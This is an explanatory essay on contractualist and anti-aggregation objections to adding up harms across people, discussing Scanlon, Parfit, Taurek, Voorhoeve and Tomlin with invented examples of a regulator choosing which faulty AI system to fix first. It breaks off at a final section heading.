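# Contractualist and Anti-Aggregation Objections to Adding Up AI Harms Across People

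## What does it mean to add harms across people?

In moral philosophy, aggregation means adding different people's gains and losses into one total. Cost-benefit analysis depends on it, as does utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. People who rank the risks of artificial intelligence usually aggregate too, often without saying so. They estimate how bad a harm would be for one person and multiply by the number of people who may suffer it. Some philosophers object to that step. The best known is T. M. Scanlon, whose theory, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. Each person rejects a principle on their own behalf, so many contractualists doubt that small losses to many people can outweigh one person's grave loss.

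Suppose a regulator knows of two faulty AI systems but has the staff to correct only one this month. One system controls a hospital drug pump, and its fault will leave a single patient in agony for several days. The other is a chatbot with twenty million users, and its fault will make each of them wait a minute, once. Each harm is certain unless the regulator corrects the fault, and no chatbot user can lose more than that minute.

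The staff give the minute a severity of 1 and the patient's ordeal a severity of one million (the figures are invented for illustration). Multiplying severity by the number of people harmed gives twenty million for the chatbot and one million for the pump, so the chatbot comes first. Staff who find this absurd can raise the patient's score to a billion, but the chatbot would still come first if it had more than a billion users. If the grave harm has severity S and each minor harm has severity s, the users take priority once their number exceeds S divided by s, so enough users would outweigh any finite score for the patient.

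In *Quantifying Harm*, a paper on measuring the harm that AI systems cause, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) call it "obvious" to sum each person's expected harm, but they warn that this can mislead. Suppose a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. It seems worse if all 1,000 belong to one poor minority than if they were picked by chance, although the sum is the same. Their worry is about who bears the harm, whereas Scanlon objects to adding the harms at all, so his objection would remain even if every victim were picked by chance.

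### Transmitter Room and Late Train

Scanlon illustrates the objection in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) with a case philosophers call Transmitter Room. In the version retold on the website Politika, Jones has had an accident in the room that transmits a live World Cup match, and he is receiving very painful electric shocks. The match has just started, and millions of people are watching. The only way to spare him is to interrupt the broadcast for about fifteen minutes. If there are enough viewers, their individual losses add up to more than Jones's pain, and a rule like the regulator's would leave him there until the match ends.

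Philosophers who discuss such cases take the common reaction to be that the station should cut the broadcast at once, without looking up the audience figures, though their impression is weaker evidence than a survey. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, has since revised a good deal of the theory around the case but still sides with Jones. He points out that the television company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match and may have taken money for it, so they have more to object to than lost enjoyment. But he thinks Jones's pain is clearly reason enough to disappoint them, so the company's obligations to them lapse and there are no such obligations left to add up. When the company has to switch off the transmitter for routine repairs, however, the number of viewers does matter, and it should choose an hour that interrupts few of them. By the same reasoning, a regulator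 deciding which of two chatbots with the same one-minute fault to deal with first would start with the more popular one.

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, the Oxford philosopher Emma Curran (2025) describes a case called Late Train. A bystander sees a large driverless train heading for an unconscious man on the track. She can pull a lever to brake the train, which will make all N passengers somewhat late. If she doesn't, the train will kill the man. Curran thinks the bystander must pull the lever no matter how large N is, and she expects readers to agree.

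If the train were long enough, the delay would cause more than lateness. Some passengers might need urgent medical care, and the economy might suffer. Curran rules out such effects by stipulation, and the one-minute limit in the regulator's choice rules them out too. But real faults in AI systems could have them. If a delay to twenty million people seriously harms a few of them, those few can point to a grave loss, and the case is no longer one of trivial harms against a grave one.

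Not everyone accepts the verdict in Late Train. Alastair Norcross, whom Curran lists among the critics of views like hers, argued in a 1998 article that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Someone who adds harms without limit has to say that for some N the bystander should leave the lever alone, which is hard to believe but not contradictory.

### Three views about adding

A *claim* is a person's reason to object to an option, based on what that person stands to lose. Curran, who mostly says "complaint", measures a claim's strength by the option's effect on the person's well-being. Scanlon also allows grounds other than well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives the example of a rule that assigns burdens by race, which its victims can object to even if a lottery would have placed an identical burden on somebody else. For the patient and the chatbot's users,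 only well-being is at stake.

*Aggregation* here means adding different people's claims into one total that can outweigh another claim. The critics don't object to adding up harms within one person's life. Ten days of pain give a patient a stronger claim than one day does, because the same person lives through all ten.

The main alternative is *pairwise comparison*, which compares one person's claim with one other person's claim, regardless of how many people are on each side. The regulator compares the patient's agony with the first chatbot user's one-minute wait and finds that the patient has the stronger claim. The result is the same for each of the twenty million users. As Curran describes it, the procedure usually leads to the option that makes the strongest unmet claim as weak as possible.

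With these terms in hand, the rival views are short to state.

- *Full aggregation* holds that one may always add harms to different people, however small each is. It tells the regulator to fix the chatbot, provided that the users are numerous enough.
- *Non-aggregation* holds that one may only compare claims one person at a time and never add them. It tells the regulator to fix the pump, whatever the number of users.
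- *Limited aggregation*, which some authors call partial aggregation, holds that one may add lesser harms against a grave one only if each is serious enough beside it. It also tells the regulator to fix the pump, because a minute's wait is too slight beside days of agony to count.

Francis summarises the limited view as holding that many somewhat less serious harms can outweigh a serious one, but that a serious harm can outweigh any number of trivial ones.

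Non-aggregation and limited aggregation both favour the patient in the regulator's choice, but they give different answers when the lesser harm is also serious. Curran's example is a choice between saving one person from death and saving ten from quadriplegia, the paralysis of all four limbs. Pairwise comparison favours the one, because death is worse than paralysis. Limited aggregation allows the ten people's claims to be added together, which Curran finds appropriate. In a more extreme case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from the work of Derek Parfit, either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The single person's claim is the strongest by one day, so strict pairwise comparison spares that person rather than the million. Equal claims are also a problem for strict non-aggregation. If five swimmers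 are stranded on one rock and one on another, a lifeguard who can reach only one rock has to choose between them. Every pair of claims is tied, so a strict non-aggregationist may end up tossing a coin.

Full aggregation has its own difficulties, even when the smaller harms are not trivial. In another of Parfit's cases, a doctor can treat either Blue, a woman who faces 100 days of pain, or a number of other people who each face 10 days. If there are eleven others, their pain totals 110 days, so adding favours treating them. Parfit thinks that most of us would treat Blue, and might do so however many others faced 10 days each. But ten days of pain is much worse than a late arrival, so someone who is sure about Late Train may well hesitate here.

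Brown (2020), in *Is close enough good enough?*, discusses a middle position between unrestricted adding and a complete ban. On this "Close Enough View", we may aggregate conflicting harms if and only if they are similar enough. The view is appealing because both extremes seem bad. In an earlier talk at the University of Oxford, Brown set out the problem with each. Unrestricted adding would permit us to inflict a severe harm on one person to prevent trivial harms to a great many. A complete ban would give the greater harm priority over any number of lesser ones, even when the difference is very slight. The Close Enough View does not specify how similar the harms must be, and Brown finds problems in several exact versions of it before proposing another.

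Contractualism and non-aggregation are different views, although the literature often treats them together. Scanlon's book barred adding harms across people altogether, which he now calls a mistake. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) offers an individualist justification for adding. An objection to strict pairwise comparison may therefore not count against contractualism.

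### Worse in total, or wrong to choose?

Curran distinguishes two ways to defend the verdict in Late Train. The first is to claim that no number of late arrivals is worse in total than a death. This is a claim about value, which Curran calls "axiological". The second is to accept that enough delays would be worse in total, but deny that this settles what the bystander ought to do. This is a claim about duty, which she calls "deontic".

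The view about value and the view about duty differ even when nobody has a decision to make. Suppose there is no lever, a faulty signal will either delay the train or let it run over the man, and an onlooker can only hope. Someone who holds the view about value hopes for the delay, however many passengers there are. Someone who holds only the view about duty may accept that with enough passengers the delay would be the worse event, but still insist that a bystander with a lever would have to pull it to save the man.

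Moral philosophers are used to gaps between the best outcome and what a person has to do, though accepting such a gap can sound inconsistent. Scanlon discusses a case of Parfit's in which Grey could give up an organ at the loss of a few years of life, and White would gain many more years from it. Donating would produce more years of life overall, yet most people think Grey may keep the organ. The gap is wider in Late Train, where the option with the better total, which is merely optional in Grey's case, is forbidden.

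Curran sets aside the view about value, partly because she finds it implausible, though she believes much of her argument would also apply to it. Contractualism does not rank outcomes as better or worse, so a contractualist can take either side on whether the delays are worse in total. Like contractualism, most of the views that follow are about duty.

Curran does not discuss rankings of AI risks, but her distinction affects how to read them. A ranking can list risks by the total harm each would do, or by which to deal with first. A critic who makes only the claim about duty could accept every figure in the regulator's table, agree that the chatbot's fault does more total harm, and still send the staff to the hospital. Better data on users and severity would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about what the regulator should do given the data.

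### Two expectations about AI risks

If we refuse to add harms across people, we might expect both human extinction and minor harms to very many users to rank lower among AI risks, since both rank high because of the number of people affected. Curran's paper lends this some support. She imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund AI security research. The research would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills a hundred million people from one in a million to five in ten million. In expectation, the research would save fifty lives and the treatment ten. Curran argues that under both non-aggregation and limited aggregation, Arthur should still treat the patients, because the research does so little for any one of the hundred million.

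Curran does not treat this result as clearly favoring the critics of adding. Some readers will conclude that the case for preventing remote catastrophes is weaker than it looked, and others that a theory with this result must be wrong. She wants a theory on which we should save the man on the track and are at least permitted to work on catastrophic risks, but she raises the possibility that no consistent theory has both implications.

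The rival expectation is that refusing to add mainly gives a higher ranking to grave harms to a few people, such as the patient at the pump, and leaves extinction near the top. This is an inference from the definitions above and goes against Curran's result. The chatbot's total consists of waits that no single user has much reason to mind, whereas extinction would kill everyone it struck. Each of those people has a claim against dying that is about as strong as claims get, regardless of how many others would die.

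In both expectations, the pump takes the chatbot's place. They differ on extinction because it is disputed whether someone who faces a small risk of dying along with everyone else has a claim as strong as death would give, or a claim discounted in proportion to the risk.

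## Why do contractualists refuse to add?

### The test of reasonable rejection

Scanlon's test applies to principles rather than to single acts. For each principle that would permit an act, we ask whether anyone, in any position the principle affects, could reasonably reject it. By "reasonably" Scanlon means only that the person has sufficient reason to reject the principle, given the reasons other people have for wanting it. He does not mean "morally justified", since that would make the test circular.

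Contractualists limit what people may object to with two rules, which Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* calls the personal-reasons restriction and the individualist restriction. The personal-reasons restriction allows people to object only to what a principle would do to them, so nobody can complain that it makes the world worse overall. The individualist restriction rules out objections made on behalf of a group.

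Suppose the regulator from the earlier example adopts the principle of fixing whichever fault does more harm in total. The patient at the drug pump can object that this would leave him in agony for days. A rival principle puts the patient first, and a chatbot user can object that it would make her wait a minute. She can't object to the users' combined wait of twenty million minutes, because no one person waits that long. The strongest objection to the rival principle is therefore a one-minute wait, which is far weaker than the patient's objection, so he can reasonably reject the regulator's principle. Scanlon wrote in his 1998 book that the sum of the smaller benefits "has no justificatory weight", since no individual enjoys it. Parfit quotes the passage in *Improving Scanlon’s Contractualism*.

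This derivation needs another premise, which may not be obvious. If every objection has to be somebody's own, the users can't pool theirs, but the patient might still have to consider all twenty million of them when he decides whether to reject a principle. A complete ban on adding also requires the premise that he need only consider the single strongest reason on the other side. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, describes as a "natural idea" the related thought that the person with the largest complaint has most reason to reject a principle. This is natural enough when one person faces agony and the rest face a short wait, but less so when everyone's loss is serious.

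### The separateness of persons

John Rawls and Robert Nozick both objected that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. As Steuwer explains the objection, a utilitarian treats everyone's benefits and burdens as if they belonged to a single entity. It makes sense for me to spend an hour at the dentist if it spares me a week of toothache. If it spares a stranger the toothache instead, nothing compensates me for my hour. In the same way, nothing the chatbot users gain compensates the patient for the agony. According to *Don’t Count on Taurek*, some philosophers put the objection in Kantian terms, saying that adding up harms treats people as mere objects and not as ends in themselves.

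This is a good argument against saying that the users' gains compensate the patient, but a weaker one against counting people. If five swimmers drown, five separate people have each lost a life, and a lifeguard can think this worse than one drowning without supposing that any single being suffers all five losses.

*The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an essay on Utilitarianism.net, describes Connie, who has enough anti-venom to save only one of two people. She sees that the total well-being will be the same whichever she saves, and she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Her mistake is to treat the two people as interchangeable, like money, when she should feel torn about which of them to save. But someone who feels torn can still believe that two deaths are worse than one.

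The premise is also open to dispute. Parfit (1973) set out a "Complex View" of personal identity, which holds that what matters in identity is psychological relations over time, some of which come in degrees. If that is right, my connection with myself in forty years may be fairly weak, and the division between one life and another is less deep than the dentist example suggests. It is not obvious what this implies for adding. We might add more freely across people, or become more reluctant to make a child suffer for the benefit of the old woman she will become.

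### Respect for the person with most at stake

The philosopher Frances Kamm offers a different reason for ignoring small harms. In her well-known example, we can save one stranger's life, or we can save another stranger's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. If we count every benefit, the sore throat determines who lives. Kamm thinks it should be irrelevant. The first stranger has as much to lose as the second, and it would be disrespectful to deny him an equal chance of survival because of somebody else's sore throat. It seems similarly disrespectful to tell the patient at the pump that his agony matters less than a great many one-minute waits.

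A full aggregationist can answer that the regulator's staff did not ignore the patient, since they gave his agony a million times the weight of a minute. This answer will not satisfy everyone, because the patient still loses to people who have almost nothing at stake. But the complaint of disrespect depends on their having so little at stake. Telling a man with two broken legs that other people have each broken one does not insult him. So Kamm's argument gives us a reason to ignore trivial claims when a life is at stake, but no reason to ignore serious ones, and Kamm herself thinks we should save the greater number when everyone faces death. Her argument therefore supports limited aggregation better than a complete ban on aggregation.

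### Justifying a policy to the person it hurts most

Scanlon thinks rejection matters because we have good reason to want to live with other people on terms we can justify to each of them. If someone complains about a policy, we should be able to reply that we took his reasons as seriously as anyone else's. When the regulator fixes the pump, she can tell any chatbot user that somebody else stood to lose far more. If she fixes the chatbot instead, she can tell the patient only that the waits came to a large total, because no one she helped stood to lose anything like what he did.

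Of the three arguments, this one fits contractualism best, because it concerns what we can say to a particular person. But the regulator also owes other people an answer. If a million people each lose almost as much as the patient does, telling them that somebody else stood to lose slightly more is a weak reply, and they may fairly ask why their number made no difference. Scanlon now accepts this point where the losses are equal. He thinks a principle that permits a rescuer to save the smaller group fails to take everyone's reasons into account.

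### One swimmer or five?

When the lifeguard must choose between five stranded swimmers and one, the losses are equal and every pair of claims is tied. In a 1977 article, "Should the Numbers Count?", John Taurek accepted that the numbers give us no reason to save the five. As Otsuka (2000) explains in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, Taurek would have the lifeguard flip a fair coin, as she would if there were one stranger on each rock. On this view, she treats all six with equal concern only if each has an equal and positive chance of rescue, and going straight to the five leaves the sixth with none. The coin gives each swimmer an even chance, so it saves three people on average, while going straight to the five saves five.

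Taurek also had an argument that applies well beyond ties. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) illustrates it with two strangers, X, who will lose his life, and Y, who will lose an arm. Taurek thinks that Y would be permitted to save his own arm if the choice were his, and that what we ought to do must be the same as what Y ought to do. He concludes that it can't be true that we ought to save X's life rather than Y's arm. Parfit says that Taurek "understates his conclusion", and asks whether some difference between Y and us might mean that we, but not Y, ought to save X. There seems to be one, since the arm isn't ours. If Taurek were right, we would not even have to prefer preventing the greater of two harms to different people, and the patient at the pump would lose his priority over a single chatbot user. A contractualist who wants to protect that patient should therefore be wary of using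 Taurek's reasoning.

In his 1998 book, Scanlon tried to show, without adding anyone's claims together, that the lifeguard must save the larger group. His tie-breaking argument, which resembles an earlier one of Kamm's, starts with one swimmer on each rock, so the two claims are tied. Then a third swimmer climbs onto one of the rocks. If the lifeguard may still save the lone swimmer, the newcomer can complain that she is treating the case as if he were not there. His life matters as much as the others', so his presence should make a difference, and it can do so by breaking the tie.

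Otsuka objected that this argument still adds claims together. On its own, the newcomer's claim only ties with the lone swimmer's. It tips the balance only because the other person on his rock has already matched the lone swimmer's claim, so the argument depends on combining the two claims, which the individualist restriction forbids. Thom Brooks points out that if Otsuka is right, contractualism fails in cases like this to provide the clear alternative to utilitarianism that Scanlon had promised. Otsuka returned to the problem in *Saving lives, moral theory, and the claims of individuals* (2006), where he observes that most moral philosophers accept a duty to save the greater number but that it is "surprisingly difficult to provide sound theoretical support" for it.

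The tie-breaking argument also has critics who are more sympathetic to Taurek. *What is Wrong with Kamm's and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* argues that by Kamm's and Scanlon's own standards it is fair to save the few. Someone who flips a coin can also deny ignoring the newcomer, since she gives him the same even chance as everyone else.

### Two broken legs against a million broken legs

Suppose one person is about to break both legs and a million other people are each about to break one. As in Parfit's case of a hundred years of agony, pairwise comparison implies that we should protect the person facing two broken legs. Most people will find this much harder to accept than the verdict in Transmitter Room.

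The tie-breaking argument makes the result look even stranger. If each of the million were about to break both legs, all the claims would be equal, and we would break the tie in favour of the million because there are more of them. But if each of their injuries were less severe by an amount they would barely notice, there would be no tie, and we would have to protect the one person instead, even though 999,999 more people would be hurt.

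According to Parfit, Scanlon's 1998 book suggested that numbers also count when one burden is not much smaller than another. That is a step towards limited aggregation, the usual repair. Van Gils, in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, lists it as one of two options open to Scanlon's followers. But it fits badly with the original reason for the ban on adding. If the total of a million small harms counts for nothing because nobody suffers it, the total of a million broken legs should count for nothing for the same reason.

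### Parfit's criticism

Parfit criticised the individualist restriction itself in *Justifiability to each person* (2003) and returned to it in a 2016 talk, published after his death. He agreed with Scanlon that utilitarians reach unacceptable conclusions about cases like Transmitter Room, but argued in the talk that Scanlon had misdiagnosed why. In Parfit's view, utilitarians are right that numbers count but wrong to think that it makes no moral difference how benefits and burdens are distributed between people.

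Parfit supports this with two medical cases. In Case One, Jack is 25 and will die at 30 without treatment but live to 70 with it. His doctors could instead treat a group of other people, who would then live to 75 rather than 70. Scanlon's restriction favours Jack no matter how many others there are. Parfit finds that too extreme for very large groups, but thinks it fairly plausible that Jack should come before eight, twelve or twenty of them. He says this is because Jack would otherwise be so much worse off than they are, not because Jack's benefit is larger.

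In Case Two, Jack and all the others will die at 30 without treatment. The doctors can give Jack forty more years and the others nothing, or give everyone, including Jack, five more years. Under the restriction, they must give Jack his forty years even if there are a million others. Parfit calls this "clearly false". He would treat everyone if there were only seven others, or six, or perhaps fewer. With seven others, eight people gain five years each, a total of forty, which is what Jack would gain alone. With six others, the total is only thirty-five, so Parfit would accept a smaller total for a fairer distribution, which a utilitarian would not do.

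A contractualist could handle Case One without adding by holding that people have stronger claims the worse off they are. Scanlon is inclined to agree that the strength of a person's reason can depend on how badly off that person will be without help. This solution fails in Case Two, because everyone starts equally badly off and Jack still stands to gain the most. Parfit concludes that the others must be able to reject a principle on behalf of their group. In *Responses* (2017), he imagines doctors who give one person twenty more years of life instead of giving a thousand people five more years each. He thinks the thousand could reasonably object that together they lose 5,000 years.

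Case Two is a serious difficulty for the strict view, but Parfit's alternative has trouble with Transmitter Room. He can say that Jones's pain should have extra weight because Jones is worse off than the viewers. But if that extra weight is fixed, a large enough audience will still outweigh his pain, just as enough chatbot users outweighed the harm to the patient at any finite severity score.

### What Scanlon gave up

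In his 2025 paper Scanlon accepts Otsuka's objection and abandons the assumption that a person need only consider the strongest single reason on the other side. He keeps the rule that any objection to a principle must rest on one person's own reasons. His new argument starts from how reasons add up for a single person. A father deciding whether to stay late at work may have two reasons to go home, because his wife wants help with a project and his daughter wants him to listen to her music practice. Together these can outweigh his reason to stay, even if neither would alone.

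The lone swimmer is in a similar position when he considers rejecting a principle that lets the lifeguard save five others. He has to take into account each of their reasons for wanting to live, so he has five reasons not to reject the principle. His own reason counterbalances one of them, as Scanlon puts it, and four remain. He therefore can't reasonably reject the principle, and the lifeguard may save the five.

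Showing that the lifeguard must save the larger group takes more work. Suppose four swimmers, W, X, Y and Z, are on one rock and three, A, B and C, are on the other, and W wants to reject a principle that permits saving the three. W can't cite the deaths of X, Y and Z as further objections of his own, since those deaths are not losses to him. But if the lifeguard must save the larger group, X, Y and Z will live as well, and their reasons counterbalance those of A, B and C. Nothing is left to oppose W's own reason, so he can reasonably reject the principle. The same is true of X, Y and Z, so the lifeguard would wrong each of the four if she saved the smaller group.

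Scanlon concedes that his view is now closer to utilitarianism. A critic may object that he is now adding without calling it that, because his view always favors the larger group when harms are equal. Scanlon replies that the adding happens within one person's assessment of reasons, where it should be uncontroversial. He still denies that people may reject a principle on behalf of a group, which Parfit wanted to allow.

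His argument works only when everyone's loss is the same. To extend it to unequal losses, we would need to know, for example, how many cases of paraplegia counterbalance one death, and Scanlon says he knows of no satisfactory general account. Suppose ten people with one broken leg each counterbalance one person with two. An eleventh person could then reject a principle of protecting the one, so the theory would tell us to protect the million. Without such a figure, the revised theory no longer tells us to protect the one, but it doesn't yet tell us to protect the million.

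### Two grave harms from AI

Strict non-aggregation gives a definite answer even when the harms come from AI. Suppose the regulator learns of two more faults and can again correct only one. The first, in a system that guides eye surgery, will blind 100,000 patients. The second, in a system that sets drug doses, will leave one patient blind and deaf in one ear. No author discussed here applies the strict view to such a case, but its verdict follows from the definition of pairwise comparison. The single patient would lose slightly more than any one of the others, so on this view the regulator must correct the dosing system.

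If the staff score blindness at 100 and blindness with partial deafness at 101 (again invented figures), the totals are ten million and 101. A strict non-aggregationist ignores the totals and ranks the faults by severity alone, so the ranking depends heavily on how finely the staff measure severity. If they record both injuries as loss of sight, the claims are equal, and anyone who accepts Scanlon's tie-breaking argument will tell them to fix the eye-surgery system. If they also record the one patient's partial deafness, that patient's claim becomes the stronger one, and the 100,000 others go blind because the staff fix the other fault.

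## Which smaller harms may be added together against a grave one?

The regulator has to add some claims together if she would save 100,000 people from blindness rather than save one patient from blindness plus deafness in one ear. But she can't add every claim if she also refuses to let twenty million one-minute waits outweigh one patient's agony. Limited aggregation is meant to allow both judgments, but it needs a rule for which claims may be added.

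### Aggregate Relevant Claims

Much of the recent debate starts from a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims, which Voorhoeve named in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) and restated and defended a year later.

1. A person's claim is stronger the more he or she would gain from help, and the worse off he or she would be without it.
2. Two claims compete if nobody can satisfy both.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough beside the strongest claim it competes with. Drop the rest.
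4. For each option, add up the relevant claims it would satisfy, and choose the option with the largest total.

Let s be the strength of a claim, M the strength of the strongest claim competing with it, and c a cut-off between 0 and 1. The claim counts if s ≥ c × M. Voorhoeve states this condition in words, so the scores and the cut-off of one tenth used below are invented for illustration.

Suppose the regulator can correct only one of three faults, and each harm is certain unless she corrects the fault behind it. A dosing system will kill one patient, an eye-surgery system will blind three, and a chatbot will waste an hour of each of its twenty million users' time. A death scores 100, blindness 40 and a lost hour 0.0003. The strongest claim is 100, so a competing claim needs a score of at least 10 to count. Blindness meets that threshold, and three cases total 120, which outweighs the death,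 though two would total only 80. The lost hours don't count, however many there are, so the regulator should correct the eye-surgery system. Full aggregation would put the chatbot first, because its users' lost hours total 6,000, as much as sixty deaths.

Voorhoeve designed the rule for public decisions about naturally occurring harms whose outcomes are certain. Applying it to AI faults extends it, because a company that caused a fault may owe its victims more than a bystander would, and because most AI harms are risks rather than certainties.

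The verdicts seem to be popular, at least among people interested in such questions. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students in London and members of a philosophers' mailing list. About 64 per cent said that enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over one young adult's death but that no number of mild headaches could. Another 31 per cent said that neither could, and only 4 per cent gave the fully aggregationist answer that both could. Voorhoeve warns that people interested in aggregation were probably overrepresented.

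Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, considers two ways to get the same verdicts by adding up every harm and adjusting the scores. Neither looks better than dropping the weak claims. The first makes a death infinitely bad, but then no number of blindings could outweigh it, and two deaths would be no worse than one. The second caps the total, so that the badness of more and more headaches approaches a limit below that of one death. If serious harms work the same way, our reason to save one more person from a severe disability shrinks almost to nothing once the group is large enough. We would eventually have to save a large group from severe disability plus one person from a headache, rather than that many people plus one more from severe disability.

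### What a person may refuse to give up

Voorhoeve tries to justify a cut-off by asking when a person may put his own interests before a stranger's life. Suppose a man can use his own money either to prevent his legs from becoming paralysed or to cure a stranger's fatal illness, and nobody else can help. Voorhoeve thinks that saving the stranger would be admirable, but that the man may save his legs instead. Cases of paralysis may therefore be added together and weighed against a death. If the man faced only a headache, he would have to save the stranger, so headaches don't count. By the same test, a chatbot user could hardly refuse to give up an hour to save somebody's life, but she could probably refuse to give up her sight.

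Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, finds this the most interesting part of Voorhoeve's view because it gives a reason to resist adding up harms that doesn't rely on contractualism. If I would have a duty to bear a headache to save your life, I can't complain if someone else saves you and leaves me with the headache. The same is true of everyone else with a headache, so there are no complaints to add up.

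This explains better why weak claims don't count than why stronger ones do. The man may favour his own legs because they are his, whereas the regulator has no such reason to favour anyone's. Taurek relied on a similar permission in his argument about the stranger's arm, but Voorhoeve draws a more modest conclusion. He treats adding as a reasonable way to settle a real conflict between two people's claims, which arises only if each may press his claim from his own point of view, and not if one of them ought to give way even from there.

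John Halstead has objected that one could always adjust a theory like this until it produced the verdicts its author wanted. Voorhoeve answers that he is using the ordinary method of moral philosophy, looking for principles that fit both our confident judgments about cases and our deeper ideals. That is a fair defence, but the test leaves room for disagreement about which harms count. Kamm, who holds a similar view, thinks quadriplegia is serious enough to count against death but paraplegia sometimes isn't. The answer also depends on how much people must sacrifice for others. If they had to give up even their sight to save a stranger's life, blindness would not count against death, and the regulator would have to correct the dosing system after all.

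Lazar also questions whether the test should always compare one person with one other. He thinks a person could be required to forgo saving both their legs if that would let enough other people each keep a leg. If so, the number of people on the other side can determine whether a person has a claim at all.

### Small steps from a death to a lost hour

With a cut-off of one tenth, an injury scored at 10 counts against a death, and eleven such injuries outweigh it, but no number of injuries scored at 9.9 would. That is odd, and Alastair Norcross, who defends full aggregation, has raised a more serious problem, often called a spectrum argument. We start with a death and move down to a trivial harm in small steps, each with a somewhat milder harm and many more victims. The figures below show one way to do this with the scores already in use.

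| Strength of each claim | Number of people | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (a death) | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 11 | 110 |
| 1 | 121 | 121 |
| 0.1 | 1,331 | 133.1 |
| 0.01 | 14,641 | 146.4 |
| 0.001 | 161,051 | 161.1 |
| 0.0003 (a lost hour) | 600,000 | 180 |

Each claim in the table is at least a tenth as strong as the claim in the row above, so it counts against that claim, and each total is larger than the one before. Under Aggregate Relevant Claims, we should therefore help the people in each row rather than those in the row above. If these priorities carry over from one step to the next, we should spare 600,000 people a lost hour rather than save a life.

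Norcross accepts such conclusions. To avoid them, we could insist that at some step no number of the milder harms outweighs the graver one, but it is hard to say which step, since the harms on either side of it could be made as similar as we like. Defenders of limited aggregation usually deny that the priorities carry over from one step to the next, and so accept a circular ranking. If a broken arm scores 6, a blinding 40 and a death 100, then thirty broken arms (180) take priority over three blindings (120), and three blindings take priority over one death. But the death takes priority over the thirty broken arms, because a broken arm scores less than a tenth as much as a death. Francis, who assumes limited aggregation in his work on risk, agrees that it leads to cycles like this even when every outcome is certain.

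How bad this is depends on what the ranking is about. Larry Temkin holds a limited view about which outcomes are better, so he has to consider that outcome A might be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, calls this a significant problem but thinks that Voorhoeve and Kamm, whose views concern whom we ought to save, have less to worry about. Tomlin points out that utilitarians can face cycles too. Suppose a prize can go to Ann, Bob or Carl. The onlookers would be happiest if Ann won and least happy if Carl did, but losing to Ann in particular would make Carl so miserable that his misery would outweigh the onlookers' preference. A utilitarian choosing between two candidates at a time should then choose Ann over Bob, Bob over Carl, and Carl over Ann. She can escape the cycle by treating "Ann wins and Carl is miserable"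 as a different option from "Ann wins against Bob", and Voorhoeve can redescribe his options in the same way.

A related objection concerns choices among three groups. If we can help either people with broken arms or people going blind, but not both, we should help those with broken arms. If saving a dying man were a third option, the broken arms would no longer count, and we should prevent the blindings. Adding this option changes our choice between the other two groups, even though we don't save the man in either case. Voorhoeve and Kamm reply that it would be disrespectful to let him die for the sake of some broken arms, but not for the sake of people's sight. Tomlin finds this reply convincing. The pairwise choices form a cycle, but this need not leave a rescuer unable to decide, because the rule gives a definite answer when all three options are open. Still, comparing hazards two at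 a time may not produce a list from most to least urgent.

Sequences of choices remain a problem for limited aggregation. Joe Horton argues that the view gives unacceptable verdicts when risk and several decisions are involved. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) shows that the same problem arises without risk and traces it to a conflict between limited aggregation and some principles about choosing over time. He rejects those principles, partly because they also conflict with what we believe about prerogatives, the permissions people have to favour themselves. A full aggregationist can keep the principles, which is some advantage.

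### Adding a death to each side

Tomlin used to accept a view like Voorhoeve's, but he gave it up after considering groups whose members face different harms, as people in real cases usually do.

Suppose a regulator can prevent only one of two AI faults. The first will break ten people's arms, and the second will leave one person unable to walk. A broken arm scores 6 and paralysis scores 50. A broken arm is more than a tenth as bad as paralysis, so the arms count, and the regulator should prevent the first fault, by 60 to 50. Now suppose each fault will also kill one person, and a death scores 100. The deaths are equally bad and there is one on each side, yet they reverse the decision. A harm now needs a score of at least 10 to count, which excludes the broken arms but not the paralysis. The regulator should therefore prevent the second fault, by 150 to 100.

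Tomlin's own examples are even more awkward. He notes that "the strongest competing claim" is ambiguous when a group contains claims of different strengths. It could mean the strongest claim anywhere in the choice, including one in the same group, or only the strongest claim on the opposing side. The two readings give the same verdict in the case above but different verdicts in others.

Suppose claims count only if they are strong enough relative to the strongest claim in either group. A lifeboat crew is heading for thirty people who will otherwise each break an arm, rather than three who will otherwise go blind. The crew then hears by radio that someone in the larger group is also dying. The death raises the bar for counting to 10, so the broken arms no longer count, and the blindings outweigh the death by 120 to 100. In Tomlin's version, the crew's ethics adviser tells them to turn the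 boat around, even though the death seems like a further reason to save the larger group. Appealing to respect doesn't justify this, because it can hardly be respectful to a dying man to sail away from him and the people beside him.

The other reading avoids this, since nobody with a broken arm has to compete against the dying man in his own group, but it fails in other cases. Suppose we were about to prevent three blindings rather than one death, then discovered four people with broken arms alongside the dying man and a billion more with broken arms alongside those going blind. The claims of the four count because they compete only against blindness, but the claims of the billion don't because they compete against a death. The dying man's side now wins by 124 to 120. This reading therefore treats people with exactly the same injury as if their claims had different force, and it lets four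 of them prevail over a billion.

Tomlin draws two principles from these cases: adding a claim to a group should never make us less inclined to save that group, and equal claims should get equal weight. He tries several other readings, finds that each breaks one principle or the other, and suspects that every reading will. Full aggregation and strict non-aggregation satisfy both principles, but he finds strict non-aggregation the least plausible view. He therefore thinks we must either accept full aggregation or find a different limited view.

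### Matching claims one at a time

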